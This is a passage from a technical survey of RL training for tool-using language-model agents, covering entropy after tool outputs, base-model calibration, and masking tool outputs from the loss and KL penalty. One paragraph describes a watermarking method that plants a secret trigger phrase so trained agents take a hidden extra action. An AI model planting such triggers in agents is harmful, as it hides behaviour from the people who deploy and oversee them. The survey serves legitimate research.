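Xue and colleagues illustrate the chain with a single run. The model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, included stretches of low probability in the second and third, and were nonsense in the fourth. The tool's output also contained very unlikely tokens, which they take as confirmation that the output was unfamiliar. But the digits of a computed answer can be hard to predict even when the format is familiar, as with the timing digits in the test summary.

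*Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao et al., 2025) reports that in runs from ARPO training, 56.5% of high-entropy tool-call turns were next to another such turn, in streaks of up to six. This doesn't establish that uncertainty carries over from one turn to the next, because chance could produce a similar figure. If a third of all turns had high entropy, in random order, 56% of the high-entropy turns other than the first and last in a run would be next to another. A difficult task could also keep entropy high throughout a run without one turn affecting the next.

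The last part of SimpleTIR's argument explains how unlikely tokens disrupt training. Reinforcement learning divides a token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. GRPO limits the effect of large ratios in attempts that did better than average, but sets no upper limit for attempts that did worse. The gradient for a token is proportional to this ratio and to

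√(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

where P(c) is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. When P(c) is 0.99, this factor is about 0.01. It is about 1.34 if the model samples a token with a probability of 0.001 after giving 0.9 to a different one. Since the factor can never exceed √2, the largest spikes must come mainly from the ratio.

Xue and colleagues address this by discarding any attempt with a "void turn", in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The 7B model then scored 50.5% on AIME24, a set of competition problems, compared with 20.8% for ordinary multi-turn training. Removing the least likely tokens from the loss instead gave only 23.3%, which is surprising if those tokens cause the problem. Xue and colleagues explain that the cutoff is hard to set and that this method still penalises good early turns when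 a later turn fails. Their results show that discarding attempts with void turns stabilises training, but not that unfamiliar tool output caused those turns.

The scores before training are more direct evidence that tools can hurt a base model's performance. Giving Qwen2.5-7B access to Python cut its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 51.9% to 18.0%. The 32B model's score fell from 43.1% to 37.0%, although its AIME24 score rose from 4.2% to 7.1%. Unfamiliar tool output is only one possible reason for the drops, because the model also has to write code that runs, put it in the required format and stop in the right place.

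### Unfamiliar text or several good options?

High entropy doesn't require any confusion. The entropy of a written action can be divided into uncertainty about what to do and uncertainty about how to write it:

H(text of action) = H(purpose) + H(text of action | purpose)

In the date parser example, a model that gave probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to three next steps had an entropy of 0.94 nats. If it could write each step in three equally likely ways, the total entropy would be 0.94 + ln 3, or about 2.04 nats, even though all nine versions might be sensible.

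In the ARPO experiment, Dong and colleagues found higher entropy after search results than after Python output. Unfamiliarity does not easily explain this difference, because base models learn mostly from web pages, so text from a search engine should be more familiar to them than bare numbers from an interpreter. Dong and colleagues attribute the general rise in entropy to a shift away from the model's own text, but they attribute the difference between the tools to search returning informative text and Python returning definite numbers. A page of search results usually suggests more possible next actions than a number does.

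Meng and colleagues' watermarking method also suggests that agents often have more than one acceptable next action. They add a secret phrase to the prompts in training transcripts, along with harmless extra actions such as listing a folder after creating a file. Agents trained on these transcripts tend to take the extra action when the phrase appears, which lets the transcripts' owner detect unauthorised use. The extra actions barely affected the agents' success rates.

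Error messages are a harder case because they can be unfamiliar and can also leave the agent with several possible repairs. Ma and colleagues' agents met many of AppWorld's errors during reinforcement learning, so if unfamiliarity caused the extra 0.235 nats of entropy after an error, that gap should have shrunk. With ProCredit, their own method, the gap was still 0.245 nats after training. With GRPO it fell to 0.129 nats, but GRPO also lowered entropy in tokens 21 to 60 of ordinary turns from 0.57 to 0.24 nats, so the smaller gap may reflect a general drop in entropy. These results make unfamiliarity less likely to be the main cause, but they come from a single environment.

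An agent may also be uncertain because only one of its options is good and it doesn't know which. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, several times from each starting position. They used a frozen reference model to measure uncertainty about each token. When the reference model was more uncertain about the action tokens, results varied more between attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The agent's choices evidently affected whether it succeeded. Uncertainty about the reasoning tokens, which made up 96% of the output, was almost uncorrelated with this variation.

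He and colleagues didn't measure entropy itself. They used free energy, which they calculate from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

E = −log Σ exp(f(v))

where f(v) is the logit of token v. Adding the same number to every logit changes the free energy but leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. The correlation is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show directly that a wider spread of probabilities goes with more varied results.

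### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varied the familiarity of the tool's output separately from the number of good next steps. An experimenter could do so by stopping a run just after a tool's reply and replacing the reply with one of four versions. For example, a pytest summary with one failure leaves several sensible next steps, while a full error trace that points to a misspelled variable leaves roughly one. The experimenter could then present the same facts in an invented layout. The two explanations predict different results:

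| Tool's reply | If unfamiliar text raises entropy | If having several good options raises entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, one good next step | Low | Low |
| Usual layout, several good next steps | Low | High |
| Invented layout, one good next step | High | Low |
| Invented layout, several good next steps | High | High |

The model has to be able to extract the facts from the invented layout. Otherwise, the experiment removes information as well as changing the format. A simple check would be to ask the model which test failed.

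The experimenter could estimate how many next steps are good by sampling 50 actions at each point and grouping those with the same effect, so that `cat` and `less` count as one choice. The agent would then continue several times from each group in a restored copy of the container. If most groups lead to success, the agent has several good options. If only one group does and the model rarely chooses it, the model can't reliably pick the right action. Many malformed commands would suggest the kind of breakdown that Xue and colleagues describe. Testing a base model and its post-trained version would show whether agent training removes the effect of an unfamiliar layout.

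### Bits per byte on held-out transcripts

Entropy can't show whether the actions a base model favours are sensible. *IQuest-Q1* compares the model with competent agents by measuring its bits per byte, during pretraining and mid-training, on transcripts from such agents that were kept out of the training data.

Like other measurements of loss, this test takes little compute and suits base models. It can also show small improvements early in training, when the model might still fail every task in an ordinary agent benchmark.

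The developers don't say whether the score includes observation tokens. If it does, the result is a weighted average:

B = s · B_obs + (1 − s) · B_act

where s is the share of the transcript's bytes in observations, and B_obs and B_act are the bits per byte for observations and actions. Peng and colleagues' coding transcripts had 22.5% of their tokens in actions. Suppose the same share applies to bytes and the rest is all observations. With made-up scores of 0.30 for observations and 0.60 for actions, the average is 0.37. Lowering the action score to 0.50 brings the average down to about 0.34, but so does lowering the observation score to 0.27. A developer who saw only the average couldn't tell whether the model had become better at choosing actions or at copying file names.

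Separate scores for reasoning, commands and observations would be much more informative than scores for only actions and observations, because the text counted as actions may be mostly reasoning. In tests of four environments, He and colleagues found that actual actions made up between 3% and 15% of the tokens their models wrote, and the rest was reasoning. If coding agents were similar, commands would make up at most about 3.5% of a transcript.

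A model that has seen other runs by the same agents in the same harness may recognise their habits, which can improve its score even when only commands are scored. Unpredictable choices, such as whether an agent types `cat` or `less`, set a lower limit on the score, but this is the same for every model tested on the same transcripts, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

*IQuest-Q1* gives no figures on whether this score predicts a model's performance after post-training. The closest evidence is that AgentFounder had both lower loss and better results on agent tasks, but Su and colleagues measured that loss only after fine-tuning.

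### Testing agent skills before post-training

The developers of IQuest-Q1 also test "atomic abilities", the separate skills that make up a long task. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tests these abilities with 5,982 questions on software work and web research. Many questions give a base model the first part of a successful run, and the model chooses the next step from a list or writes the next command. Most prompts include three solved examples.

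Qin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions when more than one next step could be valid. In the bug-fixing questions, the wrong options are steps from later in the same run. In the research questions, a language model wrote the wrong options by introducing an error into the right answer, such as repeating a search the agent had already finished. The table shows results for five base models. The first two columns of scores cover bug fixing, and the last is the average of eight scores on software work.

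| Base model | Chose the right next step | Wrote the exact next command | Average for software work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 30.5% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 27.8% | 41.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 60.9% | 28.2% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.0% | 28.6% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 52.3% | 30.3% | 52.6% |

Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters, yet it matched the next command only slightly more often than a model with 3 billion. The models differed much more when they had to choose a step from a list, probably because many commands would be good but the exact-match test accepts only one. If so, exact matching greatly understates what the larger models can do. The long prompts, which run from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, may also have contributed. GLM-4.5 scored 0% on exact commands while its smaller relative, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 27.0%, which looks more like a problem with format or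 length than a lack of skill.

Base models' APTBench scores seem to give some indication of how well the models perform after post-training. Qin and colleagues compared these scores with the post-trained versions' results on SWE-bench Verified and found a much stronger correlation than for general tests of knowledge, maths or short programs. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, six models scored between 86 and 88, but their post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the questions with the longest prompts strengthened APTBench's correlation further.

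These comparisons cover a few models from different developers, who also used different post-training. A developer with strong pretraining data may simply be good at post-training too. To show that APTBench can guide pretraining decisions, researchers would need to train two base models that differ only in their data, give both the same post-training, and check whether the one with the higher score becomes the better agent.

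## Are these probabilities calibrated?

Base models are fairly well calibrated when they answer short questions, and some kinds of post-training make them overconfident. When base models write long passages, their entropy rises well above their loss on real text. We don't know how far either result applies to tool output, because the studies behind them tested base models on questions, prose and competition code, and none measured a true base model's calibration on shell logs or API responses.

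### Two tests of calibration

Ordinary calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Suppose a model predicts the results of 1,000 test runs. In 600 of them it gives "passed" a probability of 0.9, and 540 pass, or 90%. In the other 400 it gives "passed" a probability of 0.7, but only 220 pass, or 55%. The model is calibrated on the first group and overconfident by 15 percentage points on the second. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the runs gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

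This test needs many predictions with clear results, so it suits short answers. Long passages almost never recur word for word, so nobody can count how often a given passage turns out to be right. Entropy calibration avoids the problem by comparing the model's average uncertainty with its average loss. A model that always gives "passed" 0.9 and "failed" 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and its loss depends on how many runs really pass:

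| Runs that pass | Entropy (nats) | Loss (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.33 | 0.15 | Underconfident |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | Calibrated |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.76 | Overconfident |

The entropy test is easier to pass than the ordinary calibration test. A model that always gives "passed" and "failed" a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy and a loss of 0.69 nats, whatever the outcome. It passes the entropy test even if 90% of the runs succeed, though the ordinary test would show a gap of 40 points. Cao and colleagues derive entropy calibration from the ordinary kind by replacing the right-or-wrong score with the log loss and averaging over all predictions. This averaging means that overconfidence in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others.

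### Entropy rises as a model writes

Cao and colleagues applied the entropy test to 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. The models continued 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and human solutions to programming contests. Each continuation began after 128 tokens of real text and ran to at most 1,024 tokens. The researchers compared the entropy at each step of the generated text with the loss at each position in the real text.

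The loss stayed flat or fell slightly along the real text, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. By this test, the models were underconfident, and became more so as the text got longer. The usual explanation is that models are trained to predict from real text, so when they generate text, their own earlier mistakes become part of the input and make the next predictions less certain. In theory, the gap between even an accurate model's entropy and its loss can grow with the square root of the number of steps. The most uncertain Wikipedia continuations from Qwen2.5-14B were incoherent, and one had turned into fragments of web code.

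Larger models were clearly better on code but only slightly better on prose. The error changes roughly as a power of the number of parameters. The table gives the approximate exponents and the effect of making a model ten times larger.

| Model families | Wikipedia and stories | Contest code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | 0.0 (no change) | −0.2 (error falls by 37%) |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | −0.13 (error falls by 26%) | −0.35 (error falls by 55%) |

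Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how common rare tokens are. In their simplified theory, a model goes off course when it writes a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of writing such a token shrinks with the amount of training data m as m^(1/α − 1). They measured α at about 1 for the two prose datasets, which predicts almost no improvement with more data, and 1.5 for code, which predicts an exponent of −0.33. These predictions fit the results well, but the comparison covers only three datasets.

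Terminal output may behave more like code than prose, since so much of it is repeated or fixed. The drift should also matter less for a model acting as an agent than for one writing a novel, because real tool output keeps entering the agent's transcript. A model that simulates an environment for a whole task has no real output to correct it, so it is more exposed to drift.

The results also don't show how well calibrated base models are when they read real logs, because a model could give accurate probabilities at every position in a real log and still fail this test after writing 1,000 tokens of its own.

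### Where the common claim comes from

People often say that base models are well calibrated and that post-training harms this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites Desai and Durrett (2020) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) for the calibration of base models' next-token probabilities. It also cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) for calibration on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, where one token contains the whole answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites the GPT-4 report and Kadavath and colleagues for the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training, can collapse a model's distribution onto a few answers.

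The early evidence was therefore mostly about single tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues tested full answers in over 650 experiments on trivia and maths questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under 1 billion parameters.

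One proposed explanation for calibration is that miscalibration raises the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of two-option questions but right on only 60%. Its loss is 0.696 nats per question, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Pretraining should make this easy improvement, provided that the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training data and the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

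Reasoning breaks the second condition, because a model can't predict its answer to a maths problem before working through it. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on maths. On one set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. A model that reasons about what a tool will return may likewise become more accurate but less well calibrated.

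### Which post-training does the harm?

The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so it still penalises misplaced confidence, whereas preference training and most reinforcement learning do not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which rewards confident guessing.

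Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered models' entropy on long text, and in the largest models lowered it too far, while raising the loss on human text. Lowering the sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, also reduced entropy but raised the loss. The Llama 3 models were an exception. Their calibration errors grew after tuning, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer settings.

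The chat format may cause some of the loss of calibration in instruction-tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested these models only in that format, so they couldn't separate the format's effect from the effect of training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. Tool output usually has its own labelled turn in a transcript, so a tuned model may be better calibrated on it than on its own answers, though no one seems to have tested this.

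The narrowing is clearest when models pick a number from a range, which *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined. In all 15 pairs of checkpoints that gave usable answers, the tuned model's picks were further from an even spread than its base model's. One tuned model put nearly all its probability on 17. Base models picked round numbers about as often as they would under an even spread, but picked the ends of the range only 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as a typical number in between.

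Picking a number has no right answer, so this is evidence of how concentrated the probabilities are, not strictly of whether they are calibrated. The same concentration on the digits of a test's duration would lead to a high loss. A model that gives 0.99 to one digit has an entropy of about 0.08 nats, but if all ten digits are equally common, its average loss is 6.1 nats, compared with 2.3 for an even spread. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, fine-tuning models to produce numbers with the frequencies that a prompt requests.

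### Forecasts, choices and outcomes

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against reading output probabilities as confidence. A model with 70% confidence in an answer scores best by giving that answer every time, so the answer's output probability should be 1, not 0.7. On this view, we should expect tuned models to look overconfident, because their training rewards good answers rather than accurate forecasts.

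For agents, this objection applies only to actions, because an agent chooses its next command but can only predict the shell's reply. If the agents in a collection of transcripts open the test file 60% of the time and the parser 40%, a calibrated base model gives those probabilities, while a good agent might always open the test file.

Even for observations, calibration over tokens differs from calibration over outcomes. The probability that a test will fail is a sum over all the replies that report a failure:

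P(failure) = Σ q(o | h, a), over every reply o that reports a failure

Suppose a reply has 50 tokens, and 49 of them are formatting that the model predicts with 99% confidence and gets right 99% of the time. The remaining token shows whether the test failed. If the model is 90% confident about that token but right only 60% of the time, the average gap over all 50 tokens is 0.6 percentage points, but the gap for the one result the agent needs is 30 points. The method Nakkiran and colleagues used for answers would work here too, with replies grouped by whether they report a failure.

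### Confidence in agents and simulated environments

MLE-World, the fine-tuned model that predicted the terminal output of machine-learning scripts, comes closest to making a forecast of this kind. Ko and colleagues trained it to begin each prediction with one of 82 tokens, which stand for the different types of error or for no error. Its confidence is the probability it gives the most likely token. When they divided their test programs into five groups by confidence, the model predicted error types, outputs and validation scores more accurately in the groups where it was more confident.

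This shows that the confidence is useful for ranking predictions, but Ko and colleagues don't report a calibration error. A good ranking doesn't establish calibration, because squaring every probability would preserve the ranking but change a forecast of 0.9 to 0.81. MLE-World may well be calibrated on familiar tasks, since it was trained with the ordinary loss and its final loss was almost the same on training programs (0.079) as on held-out ones (0.081). These results provide little evidence about its calibration on new tasks.

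The model's confidence also covers only the error type, not the validation score. When it predicted with at least 0.90 confidence that a program would run without an error, its predicted score was more than 5% off in 15.5% of cases.

A good ranking is enough for some uses. Ko and colleagues let an agent skip real runs when MLE-World was confident. The agent spent 19% less time on execution than one that skipped runs at random (4.49 hours per trial against 5.54), with almost the same results. But an agent that weighs the time a run takes against the chance that it fails needs accurate probabilities.

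Agents' stated confidence in their final answers is much less reliable. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model, how confident it was with and without tools. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | After reinforcement learning with the tool |
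|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues conclude that noisy search results inflate confidence, while definite results from Python restrain it. Their comparison can't establish this, because the search questions were about facts and the Python questions were about maths. The improvement with Python is also small in practice, since the model remained at least 87% confident in its wrong answers. Their measure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't give the full calibration error.

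Their training experiments are more encouraging. One of their rewards is

R = c − λ(q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence and λ sets the weight on calibration. An agent that is right 70% of the time earns the most by stating 0.7. Rewards that included calibration cut search agents' expected calibration error by up to 68%, and the best version kept accuracy competitive. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce overconfident agents if the reward covers confidence as well as success.

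All these measures concern the outcome of a program or a task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues for using the probabilities from every step of an agent's run, since existing methods usually use only the last action. That could improve forecasts of success, but it wouldn't test whether the model correctly predicted what each tool returned.

### How to test a base model on tool output

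Base models meet the conditions in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory only partly. Terminal output is a small part of web text, and mid-training adds little practice at predicting it if the developers mask observations. A direct test would take four steps:

1. Choose a base model with published training data, such as Olmo 3, so that anyone can check which logs and transcripts it has seen.
2. Collect transcripts of several agents working on code written after that data was gathered, and include shell commands and API calls.
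3. Label each position in the tool output by kind: fixed format, copied text, results that follow from the context, unseen facts or noise.
4. Give the model the real transcript up to each position, then record its entropy over the full vocabulary and its loss on the real next token.

The labels must depend on the position, not on the token that appeared there. Suppose a model correctly gives "failed" a probability of 0.3 and "passed" a probability of 0.7. Its entropy is 0.61 nats, and its average loss over all runs is the same. If the experimenter selects only the positions where "failed" appeared, the loss is 1.20 nats, and the model wrongly looks overconfident. The group should include every position where a word gives the test's status, whether that word is "passed" or "failed".

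These invented results for 100 positions show why the groups matter:

| Kind of position | Number | Mean entropy (nats) | Mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Test status | 2 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Timing digits | 10 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| All positions | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overall figures match, yet the model is badly overconfident about whether tests pass. Slight underconfidence about the timing digits hides the error.

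For status words and other short results, the experimenter should also compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, because entropy can match loss even when the probabilities are inaccurate. This comparison takes many runs. If the true failure rate is 30%, the standard error of the observed rate is 4.6 percentage points with 100 independent runs and 1.4 with 1,000. Tokens from the same transcript are not independent, so the experimenter should estimate the margin of error by resampling whole transcripts.

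Running the same transcripts through post-trained versions of the model would show where calibration changes. The most useful comparison would include one version after supervised fine-tuning and another after reinforcement learning, each with and without the chat format. If only the reinforcement-learning version became overconfident about test results, the reward would be the likely cause. If the overconfidence disappeared without the chat format, the likely cause would be the format.

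## Why are tool outputs left out of the loss and the KL penalty, and what does that cost?

An agent chooses its commands but not the tool outputs that come back, so a reward for good choices shouldn't be used to make any output more or less likely. Developers therefore use a loss mask, a list of zeros and ones that removes tool output tokens from the training loss and the KL penalty. In reinforcement learning, the mask follows from the mathematics, and agents trained without it usually do worse. The case for masking is weaker in supervised fine-tuning, where it can make a model worse at predicting tool outputs. Training on whole transcripts at that stage seems to produce better agents in some settings, though the advantage appears only after reinforcement learning.

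### The environment's probabilities cancel

Researchers call the model in training the policy, π, and write its parameters as θ. Suppose a transcript τ has a task x, actions a₁, a₂, … and observations o₁, o₂, …, and let h_t be everything before action a_t. The probability of the transcript is

P_θ(τ | x) = Π_t π_θ(a_t | h_t) · P_env(o_t | h_t, a_t)

Here π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the probability that the policy writes the action a_t, calculated as the product of its token probabilities. P_env(o_t | h_t, a_t) is the probability that the environment replies with o_t, and it doesn't depend on θ.

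Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward, E[R(τ)]. The gradient of that expectation is

∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ | x)] = E[R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | h_t)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the derivative of log P_env with respect to θ is zero, so only the action terms remain.

The environment also drops out of the KL divergence between two policies that work in the same environment. If P_ref is the distribution of transcripts that the reference model would produce, then

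KL(P_θ ‖ P_ref) = E[Σ_t log(π_θ(a_t | h_t) / π_ref(a_t | h_t))]

where the average is over transcripts from the policy in training. Each P_env factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the two divide out.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds this result into its notation by writing a transcript's probability as a product over action tokens only. The observations still affect training because each h_t includes all the earlier ones.

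Code can easily violate the two derivations because a language model also assigns a probability to every observation token. That probability, q_θ(o_t | h_t, a_t), is the model's forecast of the reply and can differ greatly from P_env. Code that treats the whole transcript as the model's own output uses this forecast in place of P_env. Because the forecast depends on θ, the observation terms no longer cancel.

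### What an unmasked policy loss teaches

GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When an attempt scores below average, the update lowers the probability of its tokens. This makes sense for the model's actions, but the attempt also contains real replies from the environment, and without a mask the update makes the model less likely to predict those too.

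Suppose 16 attempts to repair the date parser each end with a test run, and half of them succeed. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. An unmasked loss raises the probability of the line "4 passed", which pytest prints in the successful attempts, and lowers the probability of "1 failed, 3 passed", which it prints in the failed ones. Because this makes "failed" less likely in exactly the contexts where a test fails, it pushes the model towards predicting success for code that doesn't work.

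Averaging over many attempts doesn't remove this error. For actions sampled from the policy,

Σ_a π_θ(a) · ∇log π_θ(a) = ∇Σ_a π_θ(a) = ∇1 = 0

which is why an algorithm can subtract an average reward without changing the expected gradient. The environment's replies come from P_env instead, so the corresponding sum is

Σ_o P_env(o) · ∇log q_θ(o) = −∇H(P_env, q_θ)

This is the gradient of ordinary next-token training, which is zero only when the model's predictions have stopped improving. Subtracting the average reward therefore subtracts some next-token training on the tool output.

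These unwanted terms can also outnumber the useful ones. In the coding transcripts that Peng and colleagues studied, the agent wrote only 22.5% of the tokens. Observation tokens such as hashes and process numbers have very low probabilities, so the ratio between the old and updated models' probabilities can become extreme. That ratio corrects for the fact that a slightly older policy wrote the actions, but it has nothing to correct in the observations because no policy wrote them.

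Another reason to mask tool outputs is to avoid training the model to memorise them. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by querying databases, so its tool outputs contain rows of real data. Without a mask, training would reward the model for reproducing those rows, so *ReToolSQL* computes the probability ratio and the loss only on text that the model wrote. The same concern would apply to an agent that reads private files or customer records during training.

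### What an unmasked KL penalty charges for

Training code usually estimates the KL divergence from the tokens in the transcript, without summing over the whole vocabulary. The simplest estimate is the average of log(policy/reference), the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token. On observation tokens, this average is

E[log q_θ(o) − log q_ref(o)] = H(P_env, q_ref) − H(P_env, q_θ)

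This is the reference model's cross-entropy minus the policy's. The penalty therefore penalizes the policy for predicting its environment better than the reference model does, and rewards it for predicting worse.

Including tool outputs in the KL penalty could increase it substantially. ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's loss on held-out terminal output from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token. With the starting checkpoint as the reference, an unmasked penalty would have added 0.22 nats per observation token, or 2,200 nats for a transcript with 10,000 such tokens, before multiplying by the penalty's weight.

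When the KL penalty includes tool outputs, its effect on the model depends on where the code applies it. Some algorithms subtract it from the reward, which discourages the model from running commands whose output it has learned to predict. GRPO adds it directly to the loss. With the simple log ratio, this would always lower the probability of the tool's output, which is the opposite of what next-token training does.

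GRPO normally uses a different estimator, r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. This estimator is never negative, and for tokens sampled from the policy, its average equals the KL divergence because r averages 1. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) writes the penalty in this form and applies one mask to both the policy loss and the penalty, although its mask covers final answers instead of tool outputs.

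Suppose the reference gives the word "passed" a probability of 0.5, the policy gives it 0.8, and the test does pass. The simple log ratio gives a penalty of log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 nats. The other estimator uses r = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and gives a penalty of 0.625 − 1 + 0.47, or 0.095 nats.

The smaller penalty still pulls the model back towards the reference. Its derivative with respect to the log of the policy's probability is 1 − r, which is 0.375 here. Because the derivative is positive, reducing the penalty means lowering the policy's probability from 0.8. The derivative reaches zero when that probability falls to 0.5, where r is 1.

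The following table shows the average penalty for good and bad forecasts, rather than the penalty on a single token. It assumes that tests pass 80% of the time and the reference always gives "passed" a probability of 0.5.

| Policy's probability of "passed" | Policy's loss (nats) | Average of log(policy/reference) | Average of r − 1 − log r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
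| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The worst forecast scores best on the log ratio. The reference's forecast scores best on the non-negative estimator, even though a model that has learned the true pass rate predicts better. The true KL divergence from the policy to the reference is 0.19 in both the top and bottom rows, so neither estimator measures it reliably when the tokens come from the environment.

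The solution is to compute the KL penalty on action tokens only. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it this way for language models and treats observations only as context.

### Search agents with and without the mask

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of masking in *Search-R1*. They trained models to answer factual questions by alternating between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. Each query returned three passages. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. They masked the retrieved passages in the policy loss and, for GRPO, in the KL penalty too.

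One experiment compared training Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with and without the mask that leaves tool outputs out of the loss. Both runs used PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that estimates expected reward with a second trained model. Across seven sets of questions, the masked version answered 43.1% correctly on average and the unmasked version 34.3%. The masked version did better on every set, by 6 to 13 percentage points.

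This is a large difference, but other choices mattered about as much. With the mask, replacing PPO with GRPO lowered the same base model's average to 35.0%, barely above the unmasked PPO run. Comparing the masked and unmasked runs doesn't show how much of the benefit came from masking the policy loss and how much, if any, came from masking the KL penalty.

*Tool-Star* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to use a search engine and a Python interpreter, with the KL penalty's weight set to zero. Without the mask on tool outputs, the reward quickly collapsed to −1, the lowest possible value. This is some evidence that an unmasked policy loss can ruin training even without a KL penalty. *Tool-Star* notes that earlier work with a single tool had not seen such a collapse, and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

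The effect was much smaller in *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaced a real search engine with simulated search results during training. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without it, and the scores were identical on two of the seven question sets. However, the reward during training fell substantially without the mask.

| Work | Model | Tools | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
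| *Search-R1* | Qwen2.5-7B | Search | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| *ZeroSearch* | Llama-3.2-3B | Simulated search | 36.1% | 34.5% |
| *Tool-Star* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Search and Python | Reward rose | Reward collapsed to −1 |

In *SSRL* (2025), agents have no search engine and write the "retrieved" information themselves from memory. By the derivation above, that text consists of action tokens and belongs in the loss, but masking it still improved performance. Masking may therefore help partly for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text. Long passages of facts could add noise to the gradient, and masking them may concentrate the update on the model's reasoning and queries.

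*R-Search* (2025) makes the opposite choice for text of this kind. It masks the retrieved documents but keeps the evidence that the model writes from them, so that the model can learn from the reward which facts to extract. This evidence depends on documents in the context, while the text written in *SSRL* depends on what the model remembers. Rewards may work better for training a model to select facts than for correcting its memory.

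### Mistakes in the mask

Masking observations is now usual in multi-turn reinforcement learning. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) compute the loss only on action tokens. Masking mistakes can go unnoticed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide organised around failed training runs, has a chapter on masking tool calls correctly in supervised fine-tuning and another on a masking bug that silently ruins fine-tuning.

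One possible mistake comes from the way next-token training lines up its data. The target at each position is the token that follows, so the list of targets is the input shifted by one place, and the mask has to shift with it. Suppose the agent writes `cat test_dates.py` and the file begins with `import`. If we count each word as one token, a mask that doesn't shift gives this result:

| Target | Who wrote it | Correct mask | Mask that did not shift |
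|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | Agent | 1 | 0 |
| `test_dates.py` | Agent | 1 | 1 |
| `import` | Shell | 0 | 1 |

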